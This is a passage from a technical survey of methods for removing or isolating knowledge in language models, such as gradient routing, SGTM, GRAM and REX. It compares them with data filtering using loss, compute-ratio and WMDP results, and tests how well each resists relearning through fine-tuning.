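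The counts are also small because they include only the last step of the computation. Oskin zeroed components at one token position and left the other positions working normally. Tracing each component's inputs back through the network raises the count to 984 components in GPT-2 and 11,114 in Mistral 7B, or about 2 per cent of each model.

Oskin's editing results fit the earlier finding that a good place to edit a model need not be where it stores information. In the GPT-2-sized model, Oskin wrote new associations into single components that the model wasn't using. Under a strict test that allowed no spread to other contexts, 25 per cent of attempts succeeded. This rose to 75 per cent after Oskin added a threshold that kept the component inactive when the trigger word was absent.

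### Self-repair after a deletion

Backup heads are one case of a wider effect, in which later parts of a model compensate for a deleted component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied it further. Oskin compared the summed contributions of the removed components with the actual fall in the predicted word's score. The score fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of that sum, so the rest of the model made up for at least half of the expected loss.

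McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that can hide a deletion. Let a component's output $x$ normally equal some signal $u$, and let a later part add $f(x,u)$, so that the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

In self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. If $u$ is 5, the output is 5 whether or not the first component works. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the later part always cancels the first and the output is always 0. Deleting the component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but the signal reaches the output only in self-repair. So when an ablation changes nothing, an auditor can't tell from that result whether the information is gone.

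Part of the measured compensation may come from rescaling. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation before the output then enlarges what remains. Oskin notes that this can raise the scores of all words together, which hides some of the damage without repairing it. Comparing the predicted word's score with that of its closest rival avoids the problem. The two measures mostly agreed on the direction of the change in the GPT-2-sized model, but often disagreed in the original GPT-2.

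Layers also counteract one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern began to appear about a fifth of the way through pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the size of the next layer's correction also changed.

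Such a correction would make deletions look less harmful. If one layer adds 10 and the next subtracts 3, deleting the first layer's output also removes the correction, so the loss is 7 instead of 10. The same response could weaken an edit or a steering vector one layer after it enters the stream, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs large additions. The correction can't explain every case of self-repair, because they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which has the same architecture as Oskin's main model.

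## Confining knowledge to chosen parameters during pretraining

Deleting part of an ordinary model often does less than expected because of self-repair and bypasses. Developers could avoid some of this by choosing where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. Lee and colleagues did this when they trained an invented forget set into a tenth of the value vectors, but only to test unlearning methods. If pretraining kept a whole subject inside chosen parameters, developers could remove it by setting those parameters to zero.

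The usual way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which removes the relevant text before pretraining. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, measured relative to guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. But if the classifier that flags harmful text misses a document, the model trains on it like any other, and any of its weights may change. A stricter classifier misses less harmful text but also discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites one for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the target text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it discarded over 8 per cent of the training data.

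### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the label on the data decide which parameters may learn from it. Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and in the backward pass an algorithm works back from the loss to find how each parameter should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies the gradients by weights that depend on the example. If part $v$ of the network feeds into parts $u$, the routed gradient for example $i$ is

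$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

This is ordinary training when every $\alpha$ is 1. An $\alpha$ of 0 stops that example's learning signal from passing back along the connection.

In one experiment, a 303-million-parameter model was trained so that, wherever the next word was "California", gradients could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, even though the restriction had applied only to "California". Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

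In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues removed a topic from a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed the learning from selected tokens in these stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. When some of the forget stories were unlabeled, deletion raised the forget loss more than data filtering did, and the loss remained higher after retraining on 64 forget stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse on other stories, especially when more data was routed.

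The method was less precise in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had also used them for general text. The researchers then briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage, and retrained it for 20 steps on two virology examples. Its loss stayed 0.18 above the original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. This suggests that the method removed virology knowledge, though retraining on two examples is a weak attempt to recover it.

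### What SGTM sets aside and masks

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, along with their input and output weights. All other weights form the general part of the model. A classifier sorts the training text it can label confidently into two groups, and the remaining text forms a third, unlabelled group.

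| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole model | Gradients for the general part set to zero | Set-aside part |
| Labelled retain | Set-aside part switched off | Normal | General part |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Normal | Both |

After training, the developer zeroes the set-aside parameters. The rule for labelled retain text prepares the general part for this by training it to work without them.

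The set-aside part takes up a small share of each layer but spans the whole depth of the network. In the first SGTM experiment, it consisted of 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each of 12 layers, or about 3 per cent of every layer. These heads and neurons read from and write to the same residual stream as the rest of the model, so nothing forces a computation through the set-aside part of any one layer. Every layer needs a set-aside part because a layer without one could either learn nothing from the forget text or store what it learned in general weights.

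Related methods divide the removable part more finely. *Memorization Sinks* isolates the memorization of specific texts in a pool of neurons. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it by giving each source of text its own combination of neurons, so a developer can remove one source at a time.

### Why masking activations leaks

Gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues used it blocks gradients at activations, whereas SGTM blocks them at parameters. The difference matters because an MLP neuron has weights on both sides of its activation. Suppose the neuron has activation $a$ and value vector $v$, so that it adds $y = av$ to the stream, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Then

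$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = g^{\top}v$$

Masking the activation sets $\partial L/\partial a$ to zero. This protects the neuron's key, whose gradient passes through $a$, but the value's gradient doesn't depend on $\partial L/\partial a$. If $a = 2$ and $g = (0.5, 0)$, the value still receives a gradient of $(1,0)$, so training on forget text still changes the general part. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the key and value of every general neuron.

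Blocking an activation also distorts what the set-aside parameters learn. For example, a set-aside weight in an early layer might affect the loss through two paths, with a gradient of 2 through a general neuron and −1 through the other path, for a true gradient of 1. If a mask blocks the first path, the weight receives only the −1 and moves in the wrong direction. SGTM applies its mask after the backward pass, so the weight receives the full gradient.

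Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. At the end of training, the activation-masked model had about the same losses on biology and on other topics as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through its own training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the activation-masked version also let many layers learn from all the data. A more direct test used SGTM without masking the matrices that MLP layers and attention use to write to the residual stream. This version did better on general text than full SGTM, but it forgot less biology at any given level of general performance.

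### Absorption

Neither rule stops unlabelled forget text from changing the general part. The claim that the method tolerates missing labels depends on absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples to train the set-aside parameters too. Cloud and colleagues attribute absorption to the features that labelled examples create in the set-aside part. These features also help predict related unlabelled text, which lowers the error on it and so leaves a weaker training signal for the rest of the model to learn the same features.

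As a simplified example, suppose the score of a Spanish word must rise by 10, and set-aside neurons trained on labelled Spanish already supply 8. If the learning signal is proportional to the remaining gap, an unlabelled Spanish story sends the general parameters a signal of strength 2 instead of 10. The set-aside neurons are active on Spanish text, so the signal reaches them too.

If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the set-aside part doesn't help predict unlabelled text. It did fail in DEMix, an earlier method that gives each domain its own MLP in every layer and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the retain MLP alone, so that MLP had to learn their content. Deleting the forget MLP then removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

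Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, makes a similar argument: if a model can use dangerous knowledge stored in the designated parameters, training puts no pressure on it to store that knowledge again elsewhere. A commenter on the post identified this as the main point in dispute. Some pressure does remain, because the designated parameters hold little useful knowledge early in training, and in the example above the general parameters still receive a fifth of the update.

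Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained on English and Spanish. They ran test stories through it without masking and measured the relative gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta\|/\|\theta\|$, which is the size of the gradient for a group of parameters divided by the size of those parameters. This norm was larger in the set-aside part for Spanish stories and larger in the general part for English stories. Within the set-aside part, it was also much larger for Spanish than for English.

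The evidence for the general part is weaker. Its updates from the two languages were similar in size, with those from English only slightly larger. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may matter more than their size. The relative measure, which divides the gradient norm by the weight norm, also favours the small set-aside part. For example, if that part has a weight norm of 1 and a gradient norm of 0.3, and the general part has a weight norm of 6 and a gradient norm of 0.6, the relative norms are 0.3 and 0.1, although the general part receives the larger gradient. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where updates from an unlabelled story would go once the division exists, but not how the division forms when labels are missing.

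### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. The Spanish stories were the forget set. A quarter of the English text was labelled as retain data, and the rest was unlabelled. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text, they moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. The filtered models were still trained on these missed stories.

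When even a few Spanish stories were missed, the filtered model became much better at Spanish. SGTM's forget loss fell more slowly and was higher than with filtering or the original gradient routing at every non-zero rate of missed labels. With 1 per cent missed, it almost matched that of a model trained with perfect filtering. SGTM was worse at English, though, performing roughly as well as the filtered model did after 80 per cent of its training. Filtering kept Spanish out just as well if a classifier found all of it, so SGTM's advantage depends on imperfect labels.

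To measure how much still gets into the general part, Shilov and colleagues define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same forget loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw}}$$

When a fifth of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the strip was deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every Spanish token the filter misses. In the terms used for edits, leakage measures the bypass that remains after the strip is deleted.

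Leakage fell steadily across four model sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters, and in the largest it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. The absolute values may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without an adjustment they used for their other results. Deletion can make relevant words so improbable that the loss is misleadingly high, so for those other results they adjusted each model's output scores after training. The same simple adjustment could remove some of the apparent forgetting in the leakage results.

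Spanish is also easy to separate because many of its words never occur in English stories. Training on both languages updated the token embeddings, which the deletion left in place.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Biology is harder to separate from neighbouring subjects. In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, setting aside 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each of 16 layers for biology. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article a topic. Biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens, and a tenth of the other articles carried a retain label. The researchers added no labelling errors, but articles on other subjects contain some biology.

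There were two filtered models for comparison. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, Shilov and colleagues fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ that relates an ordinary model's loss $\ell$ to its training compute $C$. If an ordinary model has loss $\ell_0$ and another has loss $\ell$, the compute penalty is

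$$1 - \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, a 1 per cent higher loss counts as a penalty of about 9.5 per cent. A 95 per cent penalty means that an ordinary model would have done equally well with a twentieth of the compute, and a negative penalty means that performance improved.

| Compute penalty (%) | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
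|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The higher loss on biology text was spread over many tokens, so a few extreme failures can't explain it. Repeating the experiment with military topics as the forget set gave similar results.

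The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5 per cent in some places and 6 per cent in others. The gap to the filtered models is larger, at 15 to 20 points, because they trained for the same number of steps and used the freed compute for more general text.

Before deletion, the SGTM model already had a biology penalty of 85 per cent. It had never learned the subject well, probably because the labelled articles could train only a small part of each layer. In this configuration, SGTM mostly prevented learning, much as filtering does, and deletion removed the small amount of biology stored in that part. A looser version set aside 256 neurons per layer and also let biology text train the embeddings and the MLP value vectors. Its biology penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent afterwards, so it had learned much more biology at first but also kept more after deletion.

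### Relearning

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each model predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to recover (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

The filtered models provide a control that most relearning tests lack, because they never learned the biology. Since SGTM needed as much text to relearn it as they needed to learn it, SGTM can have retained little of the biology in an easily recoverable form. The training data contained only about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have to supply about two-thirds of that amount.

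A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general performance matched the SGTM model's, and repeated the attack. The SGTM model then recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. The SGTM model's loss fell faster at first, so deletion seems to have removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

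### Stronger filters and larger models

Both filters in these experiments removed whole articles, but filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with a 7,000th of the compute, compared with about a 30th when the filter removed whole documents. Token filtering also did less damage to performance on biology, which they wanted to keep. Token filtering would be a more demanding comparison for SGTM than removing whole articles.

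Rathi and Radford confirm that missed labels are a serious weakness. When they randomly flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which discarded far more text but missed less of the medical content. Large enough models still learned most of the other material from what was left, though with some loss of performance. A developer with plenty of data and compute can therefore partly make up for missed labels by filtering more aggressively.

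The two studies differ on how model size affects data filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning which found that a roughly constant number of malicious documents could influence models of any size. It concludes that larger models will need ever more accurate classifiers. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. They accept that the trend might reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

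### Objections and replies

The models used to test SGTM are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. Their main reason for optimism is that leakage fell as models grew, but four models below 65 million parameters can't establish a trend for models thousands of times larger. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a related method. That method also removed knowledge better than filtering did when half the labels were missing from an 800-million-parameter model's data.

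The experiments also measure loss rather than dangerous capabilities. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small to score meaningfully on tests of hazardous knowledge. That is a fair reason, but it remains unclear whether a 99 per cent compute penalty on Wikipedia's biology articles would correspond to a safe level of ignorance about weapons. Biology also makes up 3.7 per cent of the training text, which is probably far more than the share of dangerous material in real data.

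Someone could also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to be equally vulnerable. They regard SGTM as one of several necessary safeguards, including protections that work while the model is in use.

SGTM still needs labels, and absorption may help least where labels are hardest to get. In the Spanish experiment, labels were missing at random, so every kind of unlabelled story had labelled counterparts. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and the set-aside part of the model may have no features relevant to them. The Wikipedia experiment included such natural labelling errors, but nobody knew how much biology the classifier had missed. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question and haven't directly tested whether absorption explains their own result.

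Finally, the masking has to start with pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied SGTM's rule to an expanded version of a model that had already learned the target knowledge. After deletion, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The rule had kept new target data out of the original parameters but had not removed the knowledge they already contained.

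## Removable modules and experts for dangerous knowledge

A developer using SGTM deletes dangerous knowledge for all users. But knowledge of viruses that could help someone design a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines, so a developer may want to offer it to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from the public. Two methods from 2026 aim to provide both versions from one model by storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) builds that part in from the start of pretraining. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) adds it to a finished model, which would be far more convenient if it worked as well as GRAM.

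### GRAM's modules

A developer could train a separate model for each kind of customer and filter different subjects out of the data each time. With four sensitive subjects there are 16 combinations, and each would need its own training run. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues presented GRAM as a way to get all 16 versions from one run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, a consulting company that also does alignment research, and the team collaborated with Anthropic.

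GRAM adds several small MLPs, called modules, to the MLP layer in every block, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core is always on, so $m_1 = 1$. If the core returns $(2,1)$ and the virology module returns $(0,3)$, the layer adds $(2,4)$ to the residual stream with the module on and $(2,1)$ with it off. Deleting the module has the same effect as switching it off.

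The developer sets the switches. As in SGTM, the architecture doesn't force knowledge of a subject into its removable part, so training has to keep virology out of the attention heads, token embeddings and core MLP that every version of the model shares.

Training uses two kinds of batch:

- On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, but the shared weights learn from it only with probability $p_{as}$.
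- On a batch of general text, the core always takes part and the shared weights always learn. With probability $p_{cr}$, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.

A low $p_{as}$ isolates the subject better, but the shared weights then don't learn what is generally useful in virology papers. $p_{cr}$ prepares the core to work with and without modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, which is roughly 1 minus the compute penalty used for SGTM. They fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model of the same size that trains on all the data. After $s$ training steps, its loss on a given subject is

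$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps that the ordinary model needs to reach any loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio of another model with loss $\ell$ is $L^{-1}(\ell)/L^{-1}(\ell_0)$, where $\ell_0$ is the ordinary model's final loss. Suppose $A = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a final loss of 3.98. A second model has a loss of 4.27, which is only 7 per cent higher, but its compute ratio is 0.5 because the ordinary model reached that loss after about 5,000 steps.

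A model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from grammar and general science, so even perfect removal leaves a ratio well above zero. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the knowledge remains. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

Roland and colleagues measured the effect of the two probabilities on a small model trained on children's stories, with four of 48 story topics in modules. Raising $p_{as}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for topics whose module was on from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning then restored it almost completely, to 0.97. With $p_{cr}$ at 0, the modules had never been active on general text, so the model scored 0.98 on general stories when every module was off but 0.87 when one was on. With $p_{cr}$ at 1, the core had never worked alone,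 and its score without modules fell to 0.79. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on.

### Four subjects at 800 million parameters

The more realistic experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private codebase because it is harmless but rare enough to resemble one. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP, and $p_{as}$ was 0.5.

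Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. For filtering, they trained five separate models, one on the general data alone and four on the general data plus one subject each. For LoRA, they trained a model on the general data, froze it and added a small adapter for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The last column of the table shows the ratio for removed subjects after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each.

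| Compute ratio | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM nearly matched the results of filtering with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most knowledge, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. Like other unlearning methods, MaxEnt had mostly masked the knowledge.

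The LoRA version did slightly better than GRAM on both measures of removal. When Roland and colleagues swapped the designs in smaller models, building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the LoRA version's adapters as MLPs, the results hardly changed. Whether the removable part is an MLP or a LoRA adapter therefore matters less than which data the shared weights learn from.

GRAM's strong result with $p_{as}$ at 0.5 is more surprising, because the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches. The absorption effect that SGTM relies on may explain this.

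The averages don't show how much the ratio varied between subjects. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model did three-quarters of the way through training. Leakage from the cybersecurity data can explain little of this, because the LoRA version scored 0.72 and its shared weights had never trained on that data. The model evidently learned much of what is in these papers from general text and code, and deleting a module can't remove that knowledge.

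The researchers could also combine GRAM's modules, although at most one had been on for any labelled batch in training. With all four on, the ratio was 0.90 for general text and between 0.84 and 0.96 for the four subjects. Adding up all four LoRA adapters instead lowered the ratio for general text to 0.76. The published results cover six of the 16 combinations, so the claim that one run gives 16 usable models is plausible but only partly tested. Raising a module's weight from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) smoothly improved performance on its subject and left performance on general text unaffected.

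### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, using more training data for the larger ones. These results are for models that kept virology and lost the other three subjects.

| Parameters | Removed subjects: filtering | Removed subjects: GRAM | After fine-tuning: filtering | After fine-tuning: GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
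| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

GRAM's most important result is that it stayed close to filtering at every model size. The falling ratios are less reassuring because they compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. There was also only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

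Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as models grew. But the tests used the same half-million tokens of fine-tuning data per subject for every model. That was about a fifth of the 50-million-parameter model's training data on each subject, and about 0.2 per cent of the 5-billion-parameter model's. The trend supports the conclusion for an attacker with a fixed amount of text, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker's data grew with the model.

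In another experiment, the researchers removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the LoRA version had to treat unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on that text with every module on and updated all weights. With all modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods.

Fine-tuning raised GRAM's figure to 0.76, while the others stayed at about 0.85. GRAM still did better, but it lost almost two-thirds of its advantage, so some of what deletion seemed to have removed must have been easy to recover. Good results here also required modules about an eighth of their usual width, so a developer would need to know roughly how complete the labels are before choosing the architecture.

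### Mixture-of-experts models

GRAM is no help to a developer whose model already exists. REX tries to fill this gap by using a structure that many large models have for other reasons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. A small part of the layer called the router gives every expert a score, $r(x) = W_r x$, and picks the $K$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

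$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where the weights $g_i(x)$ come from the scores and add up to 1. Suppose $K$ is 2 and four experts score 3, 1, 2 and 0. The first and third experts then process the token, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing. This makes a large model much cheaper to run.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the main example here, has about 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Each of its 40 layers has a shared expert that is always active and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token. These experts are separate blocks of weights that a developer can delete. But ordinary training doesn't make them specialize by subject, so there is no biology expert to remove.

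### Moving knowledge into new experts

REX therefore adds new experts and tries to make them responsible for a chosen subject. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in October 2026 in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They tested it on three mixture-of-experts models and two subjects, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The method has five steps:

1. **Expansion.** The researchers count how often the router picks each expert on text about the target subject and on general text. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference. An expert that the router picks for 12 per cent of biosecurity tokens and 2 per cent of general ones comes before one with 30 and 25 per cent, because the latter is useful for almost everything. They keep the original experts but scale them down, by half for biosecurity in Qwen3.5.
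2. **Masking.** On general text, training sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity before the router makes its choice, so the original experts must manage alone, and only they learn. On target text, only the new experts may learn. The router learns from both, and all other weights stay frozen.
3. **Routing losses.** Two extra terms in the loss train the router to send target text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
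4. **Excision.** The researchers delete the new experts.
5. **Cleanup.** They apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers.

One routing loss concerns the average share $\bar z$ of the weights $g_i$ that goes to the new experts:

$$L_{mass} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z) & \text{on target text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

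For biosecurity in Qwen3.5, $\tau_h$ is 0.75 and $\lambda_h$ is 6. If the new experts receive 60 per cent of the weight on biosecurity text, the loss is $6 \times (0.75 - 0.60) = 0.9$. It falls to zero once they receive 75 per cent. On general text, the limit $\tau_s$ is 2 per cent.

A small share could still mean that the router picks a new expert for many general tokens. The other routing loss discourages this. Let $s_K$ be the $K$-th highest score among the original experts and $h_{max}$ the highest score among the new ones. On general text,

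$$L_{rank} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{max}))\right]$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $s_K$ is 2, a new expert that scores 1.95 adds 0.05 to the loss. The term is necessary because the mask from step 2 isn't applied when people use the full model, so the router must exclude the new experts itself.

The training sent more biosecurity text to the new experts, raising their share from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent across the three models.

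"Relocation" overstates what happened in some of these cases. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including both for Qwen3.5, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained copies of the original experts with a little noise added. The procedure instead changed which experts the router picked and how much knowledge the originals kept.

### How much stays behind

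REX's main test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which appeared in the same paper as RMU. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average. WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber cover the two subjects that REX targets. The questions are a proxy, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

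After the cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8 per cent on WMDP-Bio with the new experts attached and 32.4 per cent without them. Removing the experts lowered its MMLU score much less, from 80.1 to 77.2 per cent. The original model scored 82.4 per cent on MMLU, which makes the total loss 5.2 points. More than half of that loss comes from ten subjects in biology and health, where accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, so the method also removes a good deal of ordinary biology.

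The large drop on WMDP-Bio depends mostly on the cleanup.

| WMDP-Bio (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

The full Qwen3.5 model scored 81.8 per cent at that stage. Removing the experts lowered its score by 18.9 points, and the cleanup lowered it by another 30.5. Measured above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 kept about two-thirds of their original scores after the experts were removed, and Gemma 4 kept 84 per cent. The new experts did carry something specific to the subject, since Intern-S2 still scored 78.9 per cent when the researchers instead removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts.

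*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* takes the 48.4-point difference as evidence that the new experts store the knowledge, since reattaching them restores it. But reattaching them may also restore access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. RMU changed the experts in layers 7 to 9 so that biosecurity text would produce meaningless activations there. It did not change the new experts, and when they are reattached, the router sends most of that text through them. The later layers then receive usable activations and can apply whatever knowledge they still hold. Before the cleanup, the remaining weights answered 62.9 per cent of the questions correctly without the new experts, so much of the 48.4 points probably reflects knowledge that remained in the rest of the model.

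Ablations of the training procedure suggest that better router training would not easily fix this. With SGTM's masking rule alone, Intern-S2 still scored 68.4 per cent after excision, and the full procedure lowered this only to 64.3. Without the routing losses the score was 70.2, and without the mask on general text it was 65.9.

REX freezes the attention heads and the shared expert while it trains the new experts. These frozen parts process every token, and any biosecurity knowledge they contain remains in them. The original experts also still receive between a quarter and a third of the weight on biosecurity text. REX therefore favors the new experts for this subject but doesn't prevent the model from using the other components. Adding a real bottleneck to a finished model would mean removing the knowledge from all those other components, which is the original unlearning problem.

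### Fine-tuning with and without the experts

Developers usually continue training a model before release, for example to make it follow instructions. The REX researchers tested whether such training restores the removed knowledge by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. REX's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. RMU, which had the lowest starting score of the usable alternatives, rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the 84.0 per cent that the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

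The comparison favours REX because of the order of the steps. The researchers reattached the new experts before fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, which also removed whatever the experts had learned. The researchers also fine-tuned the model without the experts.

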